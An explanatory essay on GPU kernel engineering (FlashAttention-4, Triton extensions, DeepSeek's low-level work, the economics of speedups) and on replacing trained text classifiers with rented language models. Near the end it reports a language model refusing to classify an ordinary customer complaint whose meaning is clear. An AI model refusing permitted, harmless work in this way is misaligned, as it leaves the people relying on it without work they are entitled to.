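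FlashAttention-4 therefore alternates between two patches, so that the tensor cores process one while the other goes through softmax. According to *AVO* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to improve such kernels, some warps compute the softmax weights, others only rescale earlier results when the maximum changes, and others move data.

The kernel also computes some of the exponentials without the exponential circuits. The team's blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, gives the method. To find 2^3.5, the program splits the exponent into 3 and 0.5. Multiplying by 2³ is trivial for a computer, and a polynomial approximates the rest:

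2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, and the true value is 1.4142. The polynomial needs only multiplications and additions, which run on circuits that would otherwise be partly idle.

FlashAttention-4 also avoids most of the rescaling by doing it only when the maximum rises by more than a set threshold. The kernel can subtract a number other than the maximum from the scores, as long as it is close enough to the maximum to prevent overflow. In the earlier example, the kernel could have kept 3 as its reference when the score of 5 arrived. The new weights would be 4 and 2, the sum 7.25 and the total 25, and 25 / 7.25 is again 3.45.

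In the forward pass, Zadouri and colleagues found their kernel 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel that already used instructions specific to the B200. The team helped Nvidia's engineers adopt its techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN are about as fast. The gap with Triton matters more for the compiler analogy, because Backus feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its code ran at half the speed of handwritten code. For attention on a new GPU, Triton's code ran at less than half the speed of the team's kernel.

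Expert work of this kind can also become outdated quickly. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials at twice the rate, so the polynomial saves less time. In September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% over 24 tests (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*). For one class of inputs, they fixed the reference number in advance and never rescaled. Their peak was 1,787 trillion operations per second, against 1,583 for FlashAttention-4 on the same machine.

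The improvement averaged 11.7% when every token could draw on every other, but only 3.1% for causal attention, in which tokens draw only on earlier ones, as they do in models that generate text. The new kernel was also less precise. Its largest error in one set of derivatives was about six times FlashAttention-4's, though both kernels passed the same accuracy test.

### Gluon, TLX and "compiler catch-up"

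A Triton programmer could do little about a gap of this size. Triton's compiler decides how to divide each block of data among threads, where to store it, and when to move it. In ordinary Triton, the programmer cannot assign one group of warps to load data while another multiplies. Triton's *Introduction to Gluon* acknowledges that hand-tuned code can beat the compiler, and that when it does, "there is little the user can do to significantly improve performance" because the language hides the details.

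Their answer was Gluon, a second language built on the same compiler. It also looks like Python, but the programmer makes decisions that Triton would have made, and poor ones can make a kernel much slower. The tutorial's first array-copying kernel reaches 666 gigabytes per second on a chip that can reach 8,000. The blog post *Gluon* reports that a better arrangement of the data raised this to 6,600. It presents the tenfold difference as Gluon's advantage over Triton, but the slow kernel in the tutorial is also written in Gluon, so the comparison is better evidence of how much a Gluon programmer has to know.

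Meta's engineers took a middle course with TLX, short for Triton Low-level Language Extensions. A TLX program is a Triton program in which the programmer can assign jobs to groups of warps:

```
with tlx.async_tasks():
    with tlx.async_task("default"):
        # fetch the next blocks
    with tlx.async_task(num_warps=4):
        # multiply the blocks that have arrived
```

The code inside each task can remain ordinary Triton. Only the division of labour and the signals between tasks are explicit.

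*TLX* (Guan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the language is designed this way. If a language hides how a kernel uses the machine, programmers can't use a new hardware feature until compiler developers have worked out how to apply it automatically. This delay, which the paper calls "compiler catch-up", can be long even when experts already know what the fast program should look like, because the compiler has to find the right arrangement for any program in a reasonable time. If the language exposes everything, as CUDA does, programmers don't have to wait, but they have to manage every thread themselves.

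Guan and colleagues argue that the right unit of control is now the group of warps. Nvidia's hardware has been moving toward larger groups of threads. A single tensor core instruction involved 8 threads on the Volta chips of 2017, 32 on the A100 and 128 on the H100, and it can involve 256 on Blackwell. Neither programming individual threads nor treating a whole block as a single worker suits this hardware well.

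Their measurements support the claim that TLX gives experts enough control. In matrix multiplication on a Blackwell chip, TLX kernels of roughly 200 lines performed about as well as PyTorch's own library across 16 matrix shapes. The researchers say equivalent CUDA would take thousands of lines. In attention, TLX was close to the best available kernels on most non-causal tests but clearly behind on short causal ones. It also roughly matched PyTorch's library on the H100 and AMD's MI350, although the AMD tests covered only four square matrices, none larger than 2,048 by 2,048.

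The evidence that TLX is easy to use is weaker. Guan and colleagues asked 127 graduate students in a GPU programming course to rate short code excerpts in TLX, Gluon and two similar languages. TLX did best on a Blackwell feature for distributing work, which only one of the other languages exposed directly. The students judged how productive each language looked without writing kernels in it, and the survey did not include CUDA.

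In early 2025, Nvidia reported that unchanged Triton code for attention ran up to 1.5 times as fast on Blackwell as on the H100's generation. That is a benefit of abstraction, but the hardware's peak speed had risen 2.25 times. Developers at Meta have since been adding automatic warp specialisation to Triton's compiler. According to PyTorch's *Warp Specialization in Triton*, this makes the forward pass of attention 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with ordinary Triton, but cuDNN remains 10% to 20% ahead. The developers describe the feature as "limited and experimental", and at the time of the post they had not extended it to attention's backward pass.

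Compilers do catch up, at least for the most important operations. But Nvidia releases a new design about every two years, and a company that has just bought the newest GPUs will not want to run them at half speed while it waits for compilers to improve.

Intel's engineers reached a similar conclusion about their own chips. In *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming*, Wang, Tiotto and colleagues (2025) added control over warps so that researchers could get good performance "without awaiting compiler updates". Their kernels averaged above 95% of the speed of expert-written ones. They say more control is needed partly because the best way to divide a multiplication among warps depends on the operations around it. Square pieces suit a multiplication on its own, while attention runs better when each warp takes whole rows, because softmax works along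 the row.

Some abstractions survive new hardware, however. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford laboratory, found that Blackwell's new features fitted "pretty well" into ThunderKittens, its existing library for writing kernels in terms of tiles. Within weeks of getting access to the chips, the group had attention running at close to cuDNN's speed. ThunderKittens gives programmers more control over data flow than Triton does, which suggests that Triton's difficulty came less from being high-level than from the particular details it hides.

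### Who has to write at this level

The new languages give programmers low-level control again, but they are easier to work in than the tools Krizhevsky had. FlashAttention-4 contains no CUDA C++. Its developers wrote it in CuTe DSL, Nvidia's Python version of the CUTLASS templates, and used PTX for the few operations that CuTe DSL did not yet cover. The forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, so a programmer can test an idea much sooner.

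Zadouri and colleagues write that people with "just a few months of GPU programming experience" can now contribute useful extensions. They are describing additions to a kernel whose structure experts have already designed.

Few people need even this much. The blog post *Gluon* draws on conversations with many engineers who write GPU kernels. Nearly all of them used Triton, which they said gave 80% to 90% of peak performance for 10% of the effort. The post calls Gluon "really hard" and compares such work to security architecture, which is critical but done by a very small group. These are one programmer's impressions, and the 80% to 90% figure clearly did not apply to attention on a new Blackwell chip.

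The overlap in authors also suggests how small the group is. Tri Dao has worked on all four versions of FlashAttention. Jay Shah of Colfax Research worked on the third and fourth, and then on the TLX kernel that outperformed the fourth. Hongtao Yu of Meta helped create both TLX and that kernel.

Millions of people run models that depend on this work, and most programmers who build such models reach it through a single line of PyTorch:

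`torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v)`

PyTorch then picks a suitable kernel for the GPU. Users don't need to know about running maxima or warps, and their program gets faster when experts improve the kernel and PyTorch adopts the new version. For standard attention, this abstraction works about as well as the one for matrix multiplication.

People who use FlashAttention sometimes still need to know a few details of how it works. For example, the derivatives can differ slightly between runs because blocks of the calculation finish in varying order and the GPU rounds after each addition. FlashAttention-4 has a slower mode that keeps the order fixed, but someone trying to reproduce a training run has to know that the mode exists.

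Researchers who invent new kinds of attention have a bigger problem, since the ready-made kernel may not cover their idea. PyTorch's FlexAttention builds many variants from a template, and developers have already connected it to FlashAttention-4. *Flashlight* can compile some variants that the template cannot express, including one that subtracts one attention result from another and several used to predict protein shapes. Without such tools, a researcher would have to compare a new variant written in plain PyTorch with a standard one that specialists have been tuning since 2022, and could easily abandon a good idea because it ran slowly.

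## DeepSeek-V3 and what low-level engineering is worth

People who use cuBLAS or FlashAttention benefit from the work of experts in low-level programming without employing any. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, employed its own to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and described their work in December 2024. The company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, with slower links between GPUs. Standard tools would have left much of these chips' speed unused, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own lower-level code.

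### Training in 8-bit numbers

At the time, most laboratories trained models with 16-bit numbers. The H800's tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. So before rounding an array to 8 bits, a program multiplies it by a factor that scales its largest number to 448, and it divides by the same factor later.

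One unusually large number can spoil this. Suppose an array's largest number is 448, so that its factor is 1, and it also contains 0.003 and 0.0009. The format cannot represent either of them well. DeepSeek's solution was to give every group of 128 numbers its own factor. If the largest number in the group with the two small ones is 0.007, the group's factor is 448 / 0.007 = 64,000, and the rounding does far less damage:

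| Original number | One factor for the whole array | One factor per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0039 | 0.003 |
| 0.0009 | 0 | 0.000875 |

For the network's weights, each factor covered a block of 128 by 128 numbers.

Addition caused a separate problem, because a matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products and the H800's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. Its kernels therefore moved the total to the GPU's ordinary 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. The engineers also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

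A compiler could not have made these changes by itself, because it has to preserve what a program computes, and rounding to 8 bits changes the results. Someone who understood both the chip and the training process had to judge how much error was acceptable.

### Communication and PTX

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and route each token to eight of them. This saves arithmetic, since a token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. But the experts are on different GPUs, which have to send each token to its experts and collect the results. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computation.

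Its engineers devised a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs a batch going forwards through the network with another going backwards, so that one batch computes while the other's data travels between GPUs. If each batch needs 10 ms of computation and 10 ms of communication, two batches take 40 ms one after the other, but only about 20 ms when they overlap this way.

The copying itself occupies part of the GPU. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processors for it and used warp specialisation to divide the sending, forwarding and receiving. The transfers could still slow down the other processors by filling the cache they share, so the engineers wrote some of the memory instructions in PTX, the assembly-like language that Nvidia's compiler normally generates. DeepEP, the communication library that DeepSeek published in 2025, includes this one:

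`ld.global.nc.L1::no_allocate.L2::256B`

The first part loads data from the GPU's main memory. `L1::no_allocate` stops the processor from keeping a copy in its own cache, and `L2::256B` fetches 256 bytes at a time into the shared cache. The risky part is `nc`, which selects a fast path for data that doesn't change while the kernel runs. DeepEP uses it on data that other GPUs are still changing, and Nvidia does not guarantee the result. DeepSeek's engineers found in tests that it worked on this generation of GPU, and they gave users a setting to turn it off.

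PTX is part of CUDA, and the code around DeepSeek's PTX instructions is ordinary CUDA C++, so some press reports were wrong to say that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 GPUs. The main run took 2.664 million hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final training that made it a useful assistant took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, training cost $5.6 million.

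Many people took this figure for the cost of developing the model, and it contributed to a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price on one day in January 2025. DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, including those of the people who wrote the kernels. The $2 an hour is a rental price, and buying 2,048 H800s would take $61 million if each cost, for example, $30,000.

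The figure allows a rough estimate of what the low-level work was worth. Without any overlap, communication might have doubled the GPU hours, so DualPipe saved at most about $5.6 million. A 10% speedup would have saved only $0.5 million, perhaps enough to pay one expert for a year, so small gains were hardly worth pursuing for a single training run of this size. DeepSeek had more to gain because it could use the same kernels to serve the model to customers and to train later models.

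### DeepSeek-V4 and its tools

By the time DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026, its engineers had moved much of their work into a higher-level language. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the model would otherwise have run as hundreds of small PyTorch operations. The engineers replaced most of these with fused kernels written in TileLang, a kernel language that also lets programmers control details such as how data is laid out in memory. They used TileLang to try out new kinds of attention and to run the finished model. They also improved its compiler, for instance by adding a theorem prover that checks whether an optimisation is safe.

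DeepSeek's engineers still wrote CUDA for the most demanding step. Their MegaMoE kernel handles an entire mixture-of-experts layer, including communication. It divides the experts into small groups, so that one group can compute while tokens travel to the next group and results return from the previous one. In tests on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, the same scheme ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good kernels that did not fuse these steps, and up to 1.96 times as fast when there were few requests at once.

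The engineers also worked out how fast the links between chips need to be. For each token sent to an expert, the larger model, V4-Pro, performs 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers representing the token and d is the width of the expert:

6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

If a chip can perform no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one byte, communication can overlap entirely with computation, and faster links would not improve performance.

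DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code for consistency as well as speed. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS could give the same token slightly different results depending on what else was in the batch. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, as it does for FlashAttention's derivatives. For example, if each step is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. DeepGEMM keeps the order fixed, which lets the engineers reproduce a fault exactly and ensures that the model behaves the same way in training and in use.

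DeepSeek still had to adapt its code to new hardware, even with higher-level tools. On 30 September 2026, it released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP and three other libraries, according to Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). They explain that DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power, while Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to demonstrate its chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) suggests that the work will continue.

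### The break-even fleet

An expert costs the same whether their code runs on ten GPUs or 100,000, but the saving from their work grows with the number of GPUs. In September 2026 the trading platform Ornn put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Renting one GPU for a year at that price costs $28,733.

If software runs 10% faster, the same work takes 1/1.1 of the time, so the firm needs 9.1% fewer GPU hours and saves $2,612 a year per GPU. With ten GPUs, it saves about $26,000, far less than an expert's salary. With 100,000, it saves $261 million. The fleet at which the work pays for itself is:

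GPUs = yearly cost of the expert / (8,760 hours × hourly price × (1 − 1/speedup))

The table assumes that an expert costs $500,000 a year. It compares Ornn's H100 price with its B200 price and with the October 2025 low reported in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

| Speedup | GPUs needed at $1.70 an hour | At $3.28 | At $6.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,391 | 1,758 | 854 |
| 10% | 369 | 191 | 93 |
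| 100% (twice as fast) | 67 | 35 | 17 |

A firm with a few hundred busy GPUs can therefore justify hiring an expert who makes everything 10% faster. If the GPUs are idle half the time, the firm needs twice as many. Hardware for testing also adds to the fixed cost. Shan, Nishball and Xie write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) that an engineer who tuned software for groups of servers used to need a couple of servers to work on. Sixteen H100s, or two servers' worth, cost $460,000 a year at $3.28 per GPU per hour. This raises the break-even fleet for a 10% speedup from 191 GPUs to 367.

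Rental prices understate the value of a speedup to a firm that cannot get more GPUs or electricity. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that new software raised the output of B200s running V4-Pro from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks. A megawatt supports about 460 of these GPUs, so the improvement was equivalent to adding about 300 more without extra power.

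### Twelvefold gains on unchanged AMD chips

The largest gains from software in 2026 came on AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that retests the same chips as their software changes.

SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* credits one such gain to a single change in vLLM. The model Kimi K2.5 computes attention as 64 parallel calculations, called heads. When eight GPUs share the model, each gets eight heads. AMD's library, AITER, had a fast hand-written kernel for 16 heads per GPU, but a software check sent groups of eight to a slower general-purpose kernel. The programmers fixed this by repeating the eight heads to fill the 16 places. Half of the kernel's work is now redundant, but with four requests at a time, the speed for each user rose from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens per second.

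Other changes contributed to this twelvefold gain. AMD had also retuned its matrix multiplication kernels. Between the two tests, SemiAnalysis switched on AITER in the benchmark's settings and began dividing the model's experts among the GPUs. The published results do not show how much each change contributed.

Nvidia had a similar problem with worse consequences. One kernel in its TensorRT-LLM software worked only for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers. V4-Pro uses 7,168, so a check stopped the program with an error message. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of extending the kernel, so for more than a week the software ran with its default settings and produced nonsense.

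The longer AMD effort began when DeepSeek released V4-Pro. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* follows 26 days of work on SGLang, an open-source program similar to vLLM. Four main contributors and several colleagues made 31 improvements. They fused small operations, wrote attention kernels in TileLang and Triton, and got the model's original 4-bit weights working in place of 8-bit ones. The headline gain is 110-fold, but it compares eight simultaneous requests at the start with 256 at the end, and a GPU can usually produce more in total when it serves more requests at once. The same data also allow fairer comparisons:

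| Comparison | Tokens per second per GPU, 25 April | 21 May | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 requests, then 256 | 20.4 | 2,256 | 110× |
| Best result on each date | 67.4 | 2,256 | 33× |
| 8 requests on both dates | 20.4 | 348 | 17× |
| 64 requests on both dates | 67.4 | 960 | 14× |

Even a 14-fold gain reflects how slow the original software was more than how skilled the experts were. The chip did not change, and no program can exceed its limits, so if the new software is 14 times as fast, the old software reached at most 1/14 of the possible speed, or 7%. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers may have doubled the limit, which would raise that figure to 14%. By contrast, FlashAttention-4 reached 71% of the B200's peak, so nobody could have made it more than 1.4 times as fast.

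Shan and colleagues attribute almost all of AMD's improvement to replacing PyTorch fallbacks, the slow general-purpose code that runs when no suitable kernel exists. On the day of the model's release, AMD's MI355X produced one or two tokens per second for each user, which was too slow to use. Nvidia's GPUs ran the model well that day with both vLLM and SGLang.

Fixing basic omissions also explains part of the improvement reported in SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*. Over three months, the highest output per GPU for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model rose fivefold, and the cost of a million tokens fell from $0.32 to $0.06. One change added a fused kernel for a normalisation step on AMD's chips, which raised output by 30% in a test with one request at a time. Another part of the gain came from running the model on two or four GPUs instead of eight, which required no new kernels.

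After the 26 days of work on V4-Pro, the B200 was still about five times as fast as the MI355X at typical speeds per user, although AMD's chip has 12% more arithmetic power on paper and the same memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis blames software for the gap. The links between chips could matter too, according to DeepSeek's formula, which sets a limit of 6,144 operations for each byte the links can move. At peak speed, a B200 performs 5,000 operations per byte and an MI355X performs about 8,700, so AMD's chip might have to wait for data when the experts are on different GPUs. That could explain only a small part of the fivefold difference.

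### Cheaper chips and shared code

Many firms have good reasons to leave this work to others. If computing gets cheaper, a 10% saving is worth less, and halving the hourly price doubles the number of chips a firm needs to break even on the work. In 2026, however, prices rose. According to SemiAnalysis, the one-year contract price for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Ornn's price, which is not directly comparable, rose by 22% in one month that summer. Demand grew so fast that the H100 became more expensive, even though it was four years old and newer chips do more work per dollar.

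Shared code is a better reason. Anyone who installed vLLM 0.18 got the faster attention for Kimi K2.5 for free. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning V4 took thousands of engineering hours, and most of the results went into the public versions of vLLM and SGLang. DeepSeek also gives away much of its work, including MegaMoE, which helped triple the speed of V4-Pro on Nvidia's B300 in less than a week. In December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to its own customers, with support for both Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

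A firm should therefore compare its expert's work with the improvements it would soon get for free. If volunteers or a chipmaker would deliver the same 10% speedup three months later, the expert's work saves money for only those three months, and the break-even fleet rises from 191 GPUs to 766. A lead over competitors can be just as short. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that by August 2026 the MI355X had matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar, but that improvements to vLLM by Nvidia and the start-up Inferact then put the B200 ahead again.

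Shared code helps less when a firm's needs are unusual or urgent. Volunteers tune popular models, so a company that designs its own architecture, as DeepSeek does, has to write its own kernels. Even for V4-Pro, most of AMD's improvements were still in a separate version of SGLang in late May, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the main version was about ten times slower. A firm could get the faster speed without writing a kernel, but someone there had to know that the separate version existed, or at least suspect a problem with the main one.

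AI may also lower the fixed cost. Anthropic's head of compute used Claude to get the company's own software for running models working on AMD chips over a weekend. If a 10% speedup cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, it would pay for itself on 19 GPUs.

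## Using a ready-made model instead of training one

Faster kernels help people who already train or run neural networks. Many organisations only want a working program, such as one that sorts customer complaints into ten categories. Until recently, they needed someone who could train a model. Now they can rent a language model and tell it what to do in English. This has probably removed the need for more learning, for more people, than any GPU compiler or library has.

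### Sorting complaints in 2015, 2019 and 2026

In 2015, a company's data team might have started by having staff label 10,000 past complaints. At 30 seconds each, that would take 83 hours, or twice as long if two people labelled every complaint to catch mistakes. The team then had to choose a type of model, turn the text into numbers, for example by counting words, and train the model. A word-counting model was trained only on the labelled complaints, so it could learn to treat "refund" and "money back" alike only if both appeared in them often enough.

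By 2019, the team could start from a pretrained model, which someone else had already trained on a large amount of general text. Google's BERT had learned by predicting missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, one line of Python loaded BERT and attached a new output layer:

`AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased", num_labels=10)`

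BERT summarises a complaint in 768 numbers, so the new layer needs 768 × 10 weights and 10 constants, or 7,690 parameters. The other 110 million come with the model. The team then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on their own labelled complaints, and 1,000 labels might have been enough. Someone still had to choose the training settings and know BERT's limits. It reads at most 512 tokens, so a long complaint could lose its last paragraph, including the customer's request.

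Today the team writes a short description of each category and sends it with every complaint to a provider's model. One description might read, "Billing error: the customer says a charge is wrong. If the charge is correct but too high, use Pricing." Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, had seven language models judge whether customers' messages showed an intent to leave, and paid between $0.03 and $1.16 per 1,000 decisions. Instructions for ten categories are longer, but even at ten times the highest price, 10,000 complaints would cost $116.

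The numbers of labels in this table are illustrative:

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | 10,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Labels for testing | Several hundred | Several hundred | Several hundred |
| Skills for building the model | Turning text into numbers, choosing an architecture, training | Choosing a pretrained model, fine-tuning | Writing clear instructions |
| Skills for running it | Managing servers | Managing servers, usually with a GPU | Calling a provider's service |
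| Other skills | Defining the categories, testing | Defining the categories, testing | Defining the categories, testing |

### AutoML, an earlier attempt

Automated machine learning (AutoML) was an earlier attempt at something similar. An AutoML system takes labelled examples, trains models with many designs and settings, and keeps the one that does best on examples it has set aside. In 2018, Google began selling such a service to companies with little experience of machine learning.

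Maddock, Leitner and Wu (2026), in *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models*, describe using AutoML for a task much like sorting complaints. In late 2022, they began building a system for Google's own product teams, which collect large numbers of written survey comments. The system used an in-house AutoML platform to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category, and teams could borrow classifiers from a shared library. After a year, few teams had adopted it, although they clearly wanted automation. Labelling enough comments to train a classifier took at least as long as sorting the comments by hand. Someone with technical knowledge also had to train, check and connect the classifiers, and the team had to label and train again when new themes emerged.

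AutoML had automated the choice of model, but these teams were mainly short of labels. Their second system sends each comment to Google's Gemini with a list of categories described in English. It needs no labels for training, and researchers who can't program can change a category by rewriting its description.

This is one company's experience, but Google reached the same conclusion about text in its commercial service. In September 2024, it stopped letting customers train new AutoML text classifiers and directed them to Gemini. AutoML remains useful for tables of numbers, where the labels often exist already, as in a bank's record of which loans went unpaid.

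### Accuracy against trained models

A ready-made model does not always classify as accurately as one trained for the job. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), the best ready-made model correctly classified 65.9% of 2,000 records from a terrorism database, while the weakest of three fine-tuned models managed 72.9%. Examples would probably have helped the ready-made models, which received none. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most ready-made models matched or beat a fine-tuned one at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but most did worse at sorting texts by topic or genre, where the labels followed specific guidelines.

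Weisser and Lukassen found the opposite. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses customers who are leaving or raises false alarms. The best language model scored 0.94, compared with 0.65 for the better of two trained classifiers. But those classifiers were simple and were trained on fewer than 200 different messages. Some messages also had to be classified by which company the customer was leaving. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means that Swisscom would lose a customer to Salt, but a classifier that mostly counts words can hardly distinguish this from a switch in the other direction.

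These results make sense given where the knowledge for each task comes from. A language model can already recognize an angry customer's message. But if a company files late refunds under "Delivery" for historical reasons, the model can't follow that rule unless the instructions or some examples include it. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites research in which adding relevant examples to the prompt improved accuracy.

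Rented models are also becoming more specialised. Since September 2026, several companies have sold typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In Weisser and Lukassen's test, the six best decision models were about as accurate as the best language model and cost at most a fourteenth as much.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

When instructions and examples aren't enough, a team can still fine-tune a model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task produces another full-sized model. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each original weight matrix W unchanged and trained a correction made from two thin matrices:

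W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row. If B is (1, 2, 3) and A is (4, 0, 5), their product is:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying a column of three numbers by a row of three gives a table of nine numbers, but every row of the table is a multiple of the same row. LoRA changes a model's weights by adding a few such tables together, so it works well only if their sum can capture the change that the new task requires.

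The saving grows with the size of the matrix. In GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one of the attention matrices has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. With a rank of 4, the number of trainable parameters is:

Full fine-tuning: 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944

LoRA: (12,288 × 4) + (4 × 12,288) = 98,304

Training B and A instead of the full matrix W means training 1,536 times fewer parameters. Adapting two such weight matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers takes about 19 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues could save the result in a 35 MB file instead of a 350 GB one. Training needed 350 GB of GPU memory instead of 1.2 TB. Adding BA to W after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

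Users can still get LoRA's settings wrong. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but less efficiently once the data exceeded what the thin matrices could hold. LoRA's best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, gave clearly worse results than adapting the other layers, and no error message would warn a user who did this.

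### Tinker and the people who still design training

The start-up Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a fine-tuning service based on LoRA, so it has a commercial interest in the method. InfoQ (2025) reported the launch in October 2025. Customers write a training program as if for a single processor, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Tinker adapts it to run on many GPUs. Thinking Machines schedules the work, allocates the hardware and recovers from failures. Because each customer trains only small LoRA matrices, several training runs can share a pool of machines.

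Customers still choose the data and the training algorithm. The basic commands include `forward_backward`, which runs examples through the network and calculates the derivatives, and `sample`, which generates text from the model. Customers can combine these commands into a new training method, or switch to a much larger model by changing one string.

Other services hide more of the training process. With OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, customers upload examples and OpenAI runs a standard training procedure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought Tinker divided the work more cleverly. He estimated that users kept about 90% of their control over the algorithms and avoided about 90% of the infrastructure trouble, VentureBeat reported. Those percentages are impressions, but they describe the division of labour well. Tinker replaces much of the engineering that DeepSeek did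 to make thousands of GPUs work together, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't understand training. Thinking Machines warned at launch that "achieving good results requires getting many details right".

Tinker's early users included a Princeton group that trained models to prove theorems. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Tinker was the company's source of revenue, and that the hedge fund Bridgewater was using it to improve models for financial tasks.

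Most organisations don't train or fine-tune their own models. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose systems use language models for multi-step tasks. Fourteen of the teams used the models without further training. Teams said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and would have to be repeated whenever they moved to a newer model.

### What the interface leaves to its users

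In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that the learning code is only a small part of a working system. Engineers also have to collect and check data, deliver the predictions to other programs and monitor the results. They wrote that a mature system built around a general-purpose package might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects the package to the rest of the system.

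"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that machine learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system. A ready-made model mainly replaces that 5%. The paper's principle that "changing anything changes everything" still applies. If a team uses the model to sort complaints into ten categories and broadens its description of "Billing error", complaints will move there from other categories, so the team has to test all ten again.

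The team also has to decide what information the model receives. A complaint such as "it happened again" makes sense only alongside the previous one, which may be in another department's database. Sending this information to a provider raises privacy questions. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the systems in use or on trial retrieved confidential data. Some teams relied on contracts that forbid providers to train on the data. If regulations prohibit sharing it, a company can run an open model itself, but then it needs people who can manage GPUs.

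A company also has to plan for errors. It can act automatically on the answers a model is most confident about and pass the rest to staff. Weisser and Lukassen measured how many messages each system could handle this way while staying at least 95% accurate. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had the same overall score, an F1 of 0.90, but Haiku could handle 81% of the messages and Qwen only 59%, because some of Qwen's most confident answers were wrong. At 10,000 messages a month, staff would have to read 1,900 with Haiku and 4,100 with Qwen. The sample was small, so the true gap may be quite different.

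Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. Another Qwen model returned malformed numbers eight times, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol refused to classify "I hate swisscom, I quit", even though the customer's meaning is clear.

### Telling 92% from 95%

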